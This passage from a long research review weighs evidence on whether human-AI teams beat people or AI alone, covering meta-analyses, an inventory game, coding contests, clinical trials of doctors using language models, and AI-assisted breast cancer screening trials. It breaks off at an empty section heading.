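The largest difference in the table is between cases where people did better alone and cases where the AI did. People who were better than the AI still improved their results by working with it, but adding a person to a stronger AI usually made the results worse.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong's experiments show both patterns, because the AI was better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews and worse at classifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible here, since people alone did barely better than chance on the reviews and so had little basis for judging who was right when they disagreed with the AI.

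This pattern casts some doubt on the claim that teams will stay ahead, because AI can overtake people on tasks where people are now stronger. But the meta-analysis compares different tasks, not the same task before and after the AI improved.

Combining people and AI worked better on creation tasks, in which people produced something such as a text or an image, than on decision tasks, in which they chose from a fixed set of options. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation suits teams because it combines an original idea with a lot of routine filling-in, which AI does well. It's also possible that the AI of that period was weaker at creation, in which case this would be another form of the previous pattern. The researchers tested each factor separately, so they can't distinguish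 between the two explanations.

### How far the results apply to open-ended work

About 85% of the results came from decision tasks. The losses on these closed choices may not carry over to open-ended problems, where a team has more chance to find an answer that neither member had. Creation tasks are closer to open-ended work, but only 34 results came from them, and writing a text is still very different from planning a city's hospitals.

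People nearly always made the final decision in the meta-analysis's experiments, so it mainly tests AI as an adviser. A long project offers more ways to divide the work. The three experiments that assigned sub-tasks in advance had an average effect size of g = +0.22. The confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which is consistent with either a large gain or a sizable loss.

The AI in these experiments also predates current models, so teams using today's models could do better or worse than these results suggest. Today's models can draft, discuss and revise a plan, which allows kinds of teamwork that an image classifier didn't. They are also much stronger alone, and teams did worst where the AI was stronger than the people.

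A referee raised a different objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, arguing that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions to guard against rare, severe errors and that average performance doesn't capture this benefit. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who prevents such errors may be worth having even if the AI is more accurate on average. The objection is a good reason to measure severe errors separately, but it isn't evidence that people catch them.

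### Newer experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By late October the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

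Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than the total suggests. The project also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably includes few experiments with the newest models. The agents could also have made mistakes. A second AI system from a different company agreed with 90% of their decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the numbers it checked.

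*AutoAnalysis* reports more synergy when people and AI divide the work to some extent, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This result is encouraging for large, open-ended projects. However, the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests.

### Feedback and learning

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that people in these experiments may have done badly because they had no chance to learn. Their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, first released in December 2025, reanalyses the original 74 papers. The typical study had one session, 30 tasks and no practice. Participants were told the right answers in only 10 of the 74. Without that feedback, people could hardly work out when the AI was reliable.

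Average synergy was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with a g of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference.

The idea is sensible, but the evidence is tentative. The +0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) includes zero. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies with feedback might explain the difference. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had records of individual answers, people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. That brings a team closer to the AI's score, but to exceed that score the team also has to learn when to override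 the AI.

Since feedback on open-ended problems is often slow or absent, this remedy may also be hardest to use there.

### An inventory game

A shop loses sales if it orders too little stock and pays for storage if it orders too much. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, turned this problem into a game that 69 people played in a classroom experiment. Players repeatedly ordered a single product without knowing future demand or whether each order would arrive on time. An optimizer, which calculates a target stock level from past demand, recommended how much to order. In some games, a language model also saw that recommendation and either made its own recommendation or placed the orders itself.

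| Who chose the orders | Average score for profit |
|---|---|
| Optimizer alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the optimizer | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the optimizer | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the optimizer and the language model | 0.534 |

The last team beat the better baseline by about 10%. Baek and colleagues use a person working with the optimizer as the human-only baseline, because many companies already work that way. By this measure the model was slightly stronger than people, so the result is an exception to the pattern in the meta-analysis. However, the two were nearly equal, and the mixed pairs in the photograph experiment also did best when person and model were nearly equal.

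The average score of people working with a model can rise even if nobody does better than both they and the model would alone, because weak players may copy the model while strong ones ignore it. Baek and colleagues found a way to rule this out, even though no participant played the same product both with and without the model. Suppose 80% of people would score below some level if each used the better of their own orders and the model's. If only 30% score below that level when working with the model, at least 50% must have done better than both they and the model would alone. By this method, the minimum share of people who did so ranged from 30% to 60%, depending on the product. The average gain over the better of the two was clear for only one of the three products, and the estimate for another was slightly negative.

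People helped most visibly when orders got lost. The optimizer kept counting these orders as on their way, and the language model sometimes failed to correct this. People noticed and ordered more. They also responded to sudden changes in demand and to the seasons, buying fewer blazers in summer. Baek and colleagues point out that the model had improved on the optimizer through the same kind of reasoning. People were therefore catching the model's mistakes more than supplying a skill it lacked, and a second model might catch some of those mistakes too. The project used light models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, so a stronger model might make fewer mistakes.

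In this game, the same people added nothing measurable when they only gave general guidance every four rounds and left the details to AI, which is a popular picture of future teamwork. Baek and colleagues think that better models or a better way of passing on guidance could change the result.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

Programming from vague requirements is closer to open-ended work. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students and recent graduates four tasks each, two with a coding agent and two without, and up to an hour per task. People alone solved 18.9% of the tasks, the agent alone 0.7%, and the two together 31.1%. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested, so it contributed ideas as well as code.

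This is clear synergy, but the researchers selected tasks to produce it. They kept a task design only if the main model solved at most 5% of its versions and every other model at most 10%. The agent's very low score is therefore weak evidence of how well it programs in general. The models date from July 2025, and the researchers expect better agents to solve some of these tasks alone.

In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude from a ten-day data science contest that people working with AI outperform either working alone. The 29 teams could use any AI tools on 17 problems, such as detecting insurance fraud and predicting which patients would return to hospital. The best AI agent working alone would have come ninth. But it had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had the full ten days and up to 100 attempts per problem. The researchers had also built the data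 so that generic methods would do badly. No group worked without AI, so the contest can't show that teams using AI beat people alone.

In the contest, eight teams beat an agent working in a hurry. The agent outscored the other 21, although teams got zero for any problem they skipped.

*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 288 researchers, assigned to 103 teams, tried to reproduce published social science results, find errors in the original code and propose further checks. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, and teams that let it lead with minimal human oversight reproduced 37%. People contributed a great deal, but adding AI to a human team brought no measurable gain, so there was neither augmentation nor synergy.

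The trial is also relevant to the referee's point about severe errors. Teams assisted by ChatGPT found 0.4 more major errors per team than teams led by ChatGPT, which supports keeping people involved to catch them. But the assisted teams found fewer than teams without AI, so working with an AI may make people worse at catching major errors.

Brodeur and colleagues had results by January 2025, so the version of ChatGPT they used was far weaker than current models. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes newer agents doing this kind of work, and the 37% figure is probably out of date. By contrast, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. However, it had only 20 runs per condition and does not present its results as precise estimates of synergy.

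In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), expert reviewers rated research proposals by people working with AI higher for correctness and soundness than proposals by people working with other people, but overall quality did not differ significantly.

How a team organises its work may matter as much as who is in it. In *Human Tool* (2026), an AI ran the project and asked people for specific judgments, such as their preferences. This led to better results than the comparison group's on a planning task and a creative one. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, found that extra collaborators could make a team perform worse if nobody coordinated them. Shared memory and a designated member to approve certain actions helped, most clearly in teams of three. But software simulated the human members, so the study is better evidence about coordination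 than about human judgment.

None of these experiments compared people, today's strongest agents and teams of both on a long task with equal time for each. Cost is one obstacle. When an engineer and an agent finish a project together, their company doesn't learn how well either would have done alone, and repeating every project twice, once with each working alone, would be very expensive.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes that a company repeat only a random sample of the team's tasks. Each task has separate chances of being rerun by a person alone and by the agent alone. A rerun is more likely when its result is hard to predict or when the team's lead over that person or agent is harder to establish, and less likely when it costs more. The company predicts the results it doesn't observe, then uses the reruns to correct its predictions. If a task with a one-in-five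 chance of a rerun is selected, its correction counts five times, which keeps the average unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

In simulations where the team outperformed both people alone and AI alone, and one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, this method detected the team's advantage 77% of the time. A standard method detected it 65% of the time at the same cost. When the two comparisons were equally hard, this method did slightly worse than the standard one.

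## Medicine: doctors who consult AI against AI alone

Medicine offers some of the most direct tests of whether human-machine teams outperform AI alone. Since late 2023, researchers have run randomised trials in which doctors work through written cases with or without a language model. Several also scored the model's answers to the same cases when it worked alone.

### Four trials with written cases

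Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work on up to six cases, and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Each case described a real patient's history, examination and test results. The doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored every part. The doctors with GPT-4 did no better than those without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model made only three attempts at each of six cases. The researchers had also refined the model's instructions beforehand, while the doctors using it had to write their own.

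Choosing a treatment is more open-ended than naming a disease. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial published in 2025, gives the example of a two-centimetre lump in the upper lung that is likely to be cancer. The best next step might be an immediate biopsy for a patient who may not come back, a scan for one who fears invasive procedures, or repeated imaging for one who doesn't have long to live. In the trial, 92 doctors worked through five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Those with GPT-4 did better than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Graders did not deduct points for bad decisions, but a separate check found severe potential harm about equally often in both groups of doctors.

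The doctors in the first trial may not have learned to use the model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 58 doctors diagnosed cases after training in AI. Doctors given a language model scored far higher than those without one, and the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who had it. Both groups had the training, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from it. The unaided doctors also scored much lower than the American ones, so they had more room to improve with the model's help.

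Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, changed how clinicians worked with the AI. They gave 70 clinicians the same six cases Goh and colleagues used, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The AI assessed each case on its own, set out where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and criticised both views. One group saw the AI's assessment before answering, and the other answered first.

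| Participants | Task | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 doctors, 2023 | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 92 doctors, 2023–2024 | Treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| 58 trained doctors, 2024–2025 | Diagnosis | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| 70 clinicians, 2024–2025 | Diagnosis | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

The first row gives medians and the others give averages. In all four trials, the doctors with AI scored below the AI alone, as we would expect from the meta-analyses when the AI is stronger than its users. The gaps in the second and fourth rows could be due to chance. In the treatment trial, the data are compatible with anything from a seven-point lead for the doctors with GPT-4 to a nine-point lead for GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues may also have slightly underrated their AI, because it listed seven next steps in no particular order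 and graders scored only the first three.

Most other studies compare clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 reviews in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the gain varied a lot, and many of the reviewed studies had a substantial risk of bias.

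### The NOHARM trial

The newest three-way comparison used a much stronger model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test of medical advice from 100 cases, and later added a randomised trial run in April 2026. The cases come from messages in which general doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice about real patients, with details changed to protect privacy.

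Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every action that someone might plausibly take in each case, 4,249 actions in all. They judged how much harm it would do to take a bad action or leave out a good one. A treatment plan's score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the plan's recommendations that the experts rated appropriate, and R is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both measures weight errors by the harm at stake, so a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. A doctor who orders one useful test but forgets an urgent referral gets a perfect P and a poor R.

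In the trial, 101 general physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They had ordinary references and no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any tools they liked for the other two. Their plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below those of leading models working alone.

Many doctors hardly used the AI. Some never opened the chat, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. GPT-5.4 suggested many appropriate actions that the doctors left out of their plans. Doctors who consulted an AI outscored those who didn't by a wider margin than the randomised groups show. But doctors chose whether to consult it, so the wider margin may partly reflect differences between doctors or cases.

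Wu and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans. The combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice. The doctors must have thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 hadn't mentioned, which is encouraging for teams. But the doctors often asked GPT-5.4 one short question, so the result doesn't show that the combined plans would beat a model given the full case and asked for a complete plan.

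A second AI can fill some of the same gaps. When Wu and colleagues had models review each other's plans, some combinations beat the best single model, provided a strong model made the final decision. Results were 2.6 points better on average when a model reviewed another model's plan than when it reviewed its own.

The scoring may understate how well the doctors did. The grading program treated anything unstated as missing, so a doctor who took a follow-up visit for granted lost points. The list of possible actions also came largely from eight language models, so a doctor probably got no credit for a good idea that none of them had proposed. Although the models scored higher, their advice was not always safe. Depending on the system, following it risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, usually because it left something out, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

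### Good advice ignored and bad advice taken

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each on skin disease. The physicians answered, saw an AI's answer with links to its sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Based on the study's counts, the AI alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so this was augmentation without synergy. The physicians correctly overrode it 31 times, but they gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 17 times. Ignoring good advice therefore led to about four times as many errors as accepting bad advice. If the physicians had always known whether to trust the AI or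 themselves, they would have been right 94% of the time.

The sources made physicians more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions in which a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 in which none did. These last samples are small, but the difference is very large. If a hospital makes its AI more persuasive, its doctors may ignore much less correct advice but also catch far fewer of the AI's errors.

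Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for it in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations.

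The planted errors clearly hurt the doctors' performance, but their first-choice diagnosis was still right 76% of the time. Doctors who simply copied ChatGPT would have been right about 50% of the time if every planted error made its leading diagnosis wrong. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether such unreliable advice is worse than none. An AI that is wrong half the time is also unlike the ones in the other trials, and rarer errors may be harder to notice.

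Doctors can bias the AI too. Everett and colleagues asked their AI for an independent assessment, whether it went before or after the clinician. When it went first, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of the cases they checked. When it had already seen the clinician's answers, this rose to 48%, even though it was instructed to disregard them. Much of its second opinion therefore repeated what the clinician had said. One remedy would be to run the AI on the case alone, in a separate chat, before either side sees the other's answer.

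In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in 21 versions of eight models, using 61 published cases and simulated clinicians. Seeing an expert's reasoning made the models 20.4 points more likely, on average, to include the right diagnosis in their lists. Some of that gain came from copying the expert's list, which contained the right diagnosis. Seeing the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the diagnosis made the models 5.4 points less likely to include it.

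The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points of accuracy after misleading input, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters considered potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Newer models seem to resist bad input better, though 11% is still too high for advice that could kill someone. Lopez and colleagues told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, and all three recovered the lost accuracy.

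### Explaining treatment to families

Doctors and AI did better together at a writing task. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, wrote three scenarios about patients close to death in intensive care, with 15 questions that patients or relatives might ask. Each question got three answers: one by an intensive-care doctor without AI, one by GPT-5 alone, and one drafted by GPT-5 and revised by a different doctor. Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside health care rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

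| Median rating out of 5 | Doctor | AI | Doctor revising AI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity, rated by professionals | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Empathy, rated by professionals | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Empathy, rated by others | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

This is synergy on all three measures, which fits the earlier meta-analysis's tentative finding that teams do better at creating things than at choosing between options. The doctor and the AI were also about equally good to begin with, and pairs tend to gain most in that situation.

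It is less clear that the AI caused the improvement. Nobody revised the doctors' own drafts, so the gain might come from having any second person revise a draft. A second AI might also have improved GPT-5's drafts. Different doctors wrote the unaided and the revised answers, and the raters often disagreed. None of the raters were patients or relatives in such a situation.

### What written cases leave out

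In the trials with written cases, the AI "alone" began after people had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests and decided what to write down. Full automation would have to include those steps. Everett and colleagues add that written cases may favour language models, which have often trained on similar texts.

Taking the history is the easiest of these steps to simulate. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Polish doctors with five AI systems. They questioned simulated patients, decided when they had asked enough, and gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The medical AI Doctorina chose the right main diagnosis in 82% of 150 cases, compared with 57% for the doctors. The four general-purpose models scored between 67% and 79%. Doctorina's treatment plans scored 84 out of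 100, compared with 61 for the doctors' plans.

The study did not test doctors working with AI, but its results hint at what they might have added. In eight cases, all five AI systems missed the diagnosis, and in seven of those, every doctor who saw the case missed it too. In 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong, at least one of the other four models was right. A second AI would therefore have been a promising source of corrections, if someone could tell when to believe it. But only one or two doctors saw each case, and most of the researchers work for Doctorina's maker.

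Results are mixed when the patients aren't synthetic. Nkansah and colleagues describe a trial in which AMIE, a Google system, diagnosed more accurately than primary-care doctors in text conversations with actors. In another test they describe, which used cases from real patient data, general-purpose models did worse than doctors, and worse still when they had to gather information step by step. That test used models from 2024 or earlier, so its result may no longer hold.

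Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an AI assistant listened and suggested questions and diagnoses during the conversation. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without. However, the unaided doctors couldn't look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the assistant's maker.

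The assistant also ran unseen during the unaided consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors made the same mistake 38.8% of the time without seeing the suggestion, and 55.8% of the time when they could see it. The difference may be due to chance, but the first figure alone means that the doctors would often have failed to catch the assistant's mistakes.

Simulations haven't replaced the physical examination, because the simulated patient reports the findings. A person still has to examine real patients until machines can do things like feel an abdomen. The Stanford cases came from real requests with missing information, but Wu and colleagues added details to make them clear enough to judge, so ordinary practice is probably harder for both doctors and AI.

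Patients' wishes are even harder to put in writing, since they may change as the patient learns more. A doctor who sees the patient again in a week can change a treatment that isn't working, and so could an AI that stayed in touch, but a trial that scores only one written plan doesn't measure this.

### Patients in real clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in Kenya that followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. The staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors. According to ReachMD, a medical education service, 52 of them had a tool called AI Consult and 51 did not.

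GPT-4o read clinicians' notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes, and the clinicians decided what to do about each warning. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool by Penda and OpenAI, covers 39,849 visits. It reports that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the randomised trial, reviewers also gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But their patients did no better. The medical reference service epocrates reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain.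 Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar.

The trial recorded only about 200 treatment failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and two weeks is too short to see the value of finding a heart defect. Even so, its result is a reason for caution about all trials that score written plans. If better plans don't make patients measurably healthier, the AI's lead over assisted doctors in those trials may not either.

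No published trial appears to have compared patients' health under clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, and AI alone. The Kenyan trial included the first two. Testing AI alone would require treating some patients without a clinician, which few ethics committees would allow for serious illness.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a plan for each patient, which they could then revise after feedback from a language model. Physicians who examined and treated the same patients judged both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Researchers could partly test AI alone, without letting it treat anyone, by adding a third plan written only by the AI and having the physicians judge it in the same way.

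Utah was the first US state to let a chatbot, made by Doctronic, renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Constantin (2026) in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The state's medical board wanted the pilot stopped. Utah has instead expanded its programme, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that an AI may now also issue a patient's first prescription for acne, but a doctor must review every case.

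Permission to renew prescriptions isn't evidence that the chatbot does it as well as a doctor. Renewals are also among the least open-ended decisions in medicine, since a clinician has already chosen the drug. But they are frequent and usually low-risk, so they suit the missing trial. Utah could randomly assign requests to a doctor, a doctor with the chatbot, or the chatbot alone, then count the harmful renewals and the patients who went without their medicine.

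## Medicine: dividing scans between radiologists and AI

Breast cancer screening is the best-tested case of delegation. Programmes screen so many women that a trial can enrol 100,000 in under two years. Only about five in every 1,000 have a cancer that radiologists find, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal scans. An AI system can score each scan before anyone looks at it, and the programme can use the score to decide who reads it. Unlike the written cases that doctors and language models worked through, screening also produces real outcomes, namely biopsies and later diagnoses.

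In many countries, two radiologists read every scan separately, and a further discussion settles their disagreements. The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the programme calls back for more tests. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found:

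sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI. In the second group, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

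*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. Measuring interval cancers required two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

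| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

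The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screening rounds (interval cancers). Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later round, and some might never have caused harm. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra cancers found would still have raised sensitivity to 78%. Earlier detection may still have helped many of these women, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive.

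MASAI shows that one or two radiologists with AI did at least as well as two without it. Because no group had AI read the scans alone, the trial leaves open whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The trial also both sent most scans to a single radiologist and provided the AI's scores and marks. Using a single reader explains the saving in work, while the scores and marks probably contributed more to the detection of extra cancers.

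Results from routine screening in Germany and Denmark also lack a comparison with AI alone. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, programmes in Germany found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while those in Denmark found 8.2 with AI and 7.0 without it.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

The Spanish AITIC trial went further by letting AI clear low-risk scans with no human reader. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared this approach with standard reading by two radiologists, using scans from 31,301 women. Under the plan registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, humans would read only scans with scores above 7.

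Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, close to the programme's usual ratio. The increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, detection and recall rates stayed about the same.

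Full automation in AITIC saved time, but all the extra cancers must have been found in the third or so of scans that people still read with AI, since clearing a scan can't find a cancer. Any harm from full automation is harder to detect, because a cancer on a cleared scan that the standard readers also missed would appear only later, as an interval cancer.

A low risk score does not provide the certainty that Peng and colleagues require before a team can safely leave a case to one member. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues want programmes that adopt the method to check image quality automatically and keep monitoring the AI's performance. If nobody looks at most scans, a software fault could go unnoticed for a long time.

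### ScreenTrustCAD and the missing comparison

A study at a Stockholm hospital comes closer to testing a team against AI alone. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI system read scans from 55,581 women without seeing each other's answers. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists who could see the AI's findings discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of first readers would have found.

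| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

With AI as the only first reader, the programme would have found four fewer cancers than with two radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and recalled 47% fewer women. But the AI worked alone only at the first stage, and people then discarded 2,301 of its 3,162 flags. If every flagged scan had led to a recall, almost twice as many women would have been recalled as with two radiologists. The "AI alone" row therefore describes another form of delegation, in which the AI clears 94% of scans and people judge the rest.

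Adding one radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers found from 246 to 261, which was also more than a pair of radiologists found. It also led to 695 more recalls, about 46 for each extra cancer. Whether that is worth it depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against the fear a recall causes. A programme could also try to find more cancers by lowering the score at which the AI flags a scan. Dembrower and colleagues kept that score fixed, so we can't tell from their results which method would find more cancers for the same number of recalls.

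The discussions may have put the AI at a disadvantage. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists were inclined to dismiss a scan flagged only by the AI, because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, they report that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged their scan than if a radiologist had. However, the study can't compare how many interval cancers each combination of readers would have missed at screening, because every woman had the benefit of all three readers.

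AI does less well alone in some programmes. In a study of 26,693 American mammograms from 2010 to 2019, radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.6% and the AI 74.4%, according to Imaging Technology News (2025). Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the AI would also have recalled 14% of women, compared with 7.2% for the radiologists. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists because it counted only cancers diagnosed within a year. Women they recalled were likely to be diagnosed in that time, while a cancer that only the AI would have flagged could easily go undiagnosed for longer. This bias can't explain all of the AI's extra recalls. By contrast, ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* (2026) describes a British study of more than 175,000 women in which Google's AI was about as accurate as radiologists, and sometimes more so.

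AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes the clearest case of synergy, an earlier test on stored scans. The AI cleared the scans it rated as normal and helped radiologists with the others.

| | AI alone | Average radiologist alone | AI clears some, radiologist reads the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 84.6% | 87.2% | 89.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 91.3% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

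The combination was better on both measures, so it did not find more cancers just by recalling more patients. The AI was weaker than the radiologists, and people usually gain from working with AI in such cases. Radiologists in a live programme might read scans differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy ones.

### Who settles the disagreements

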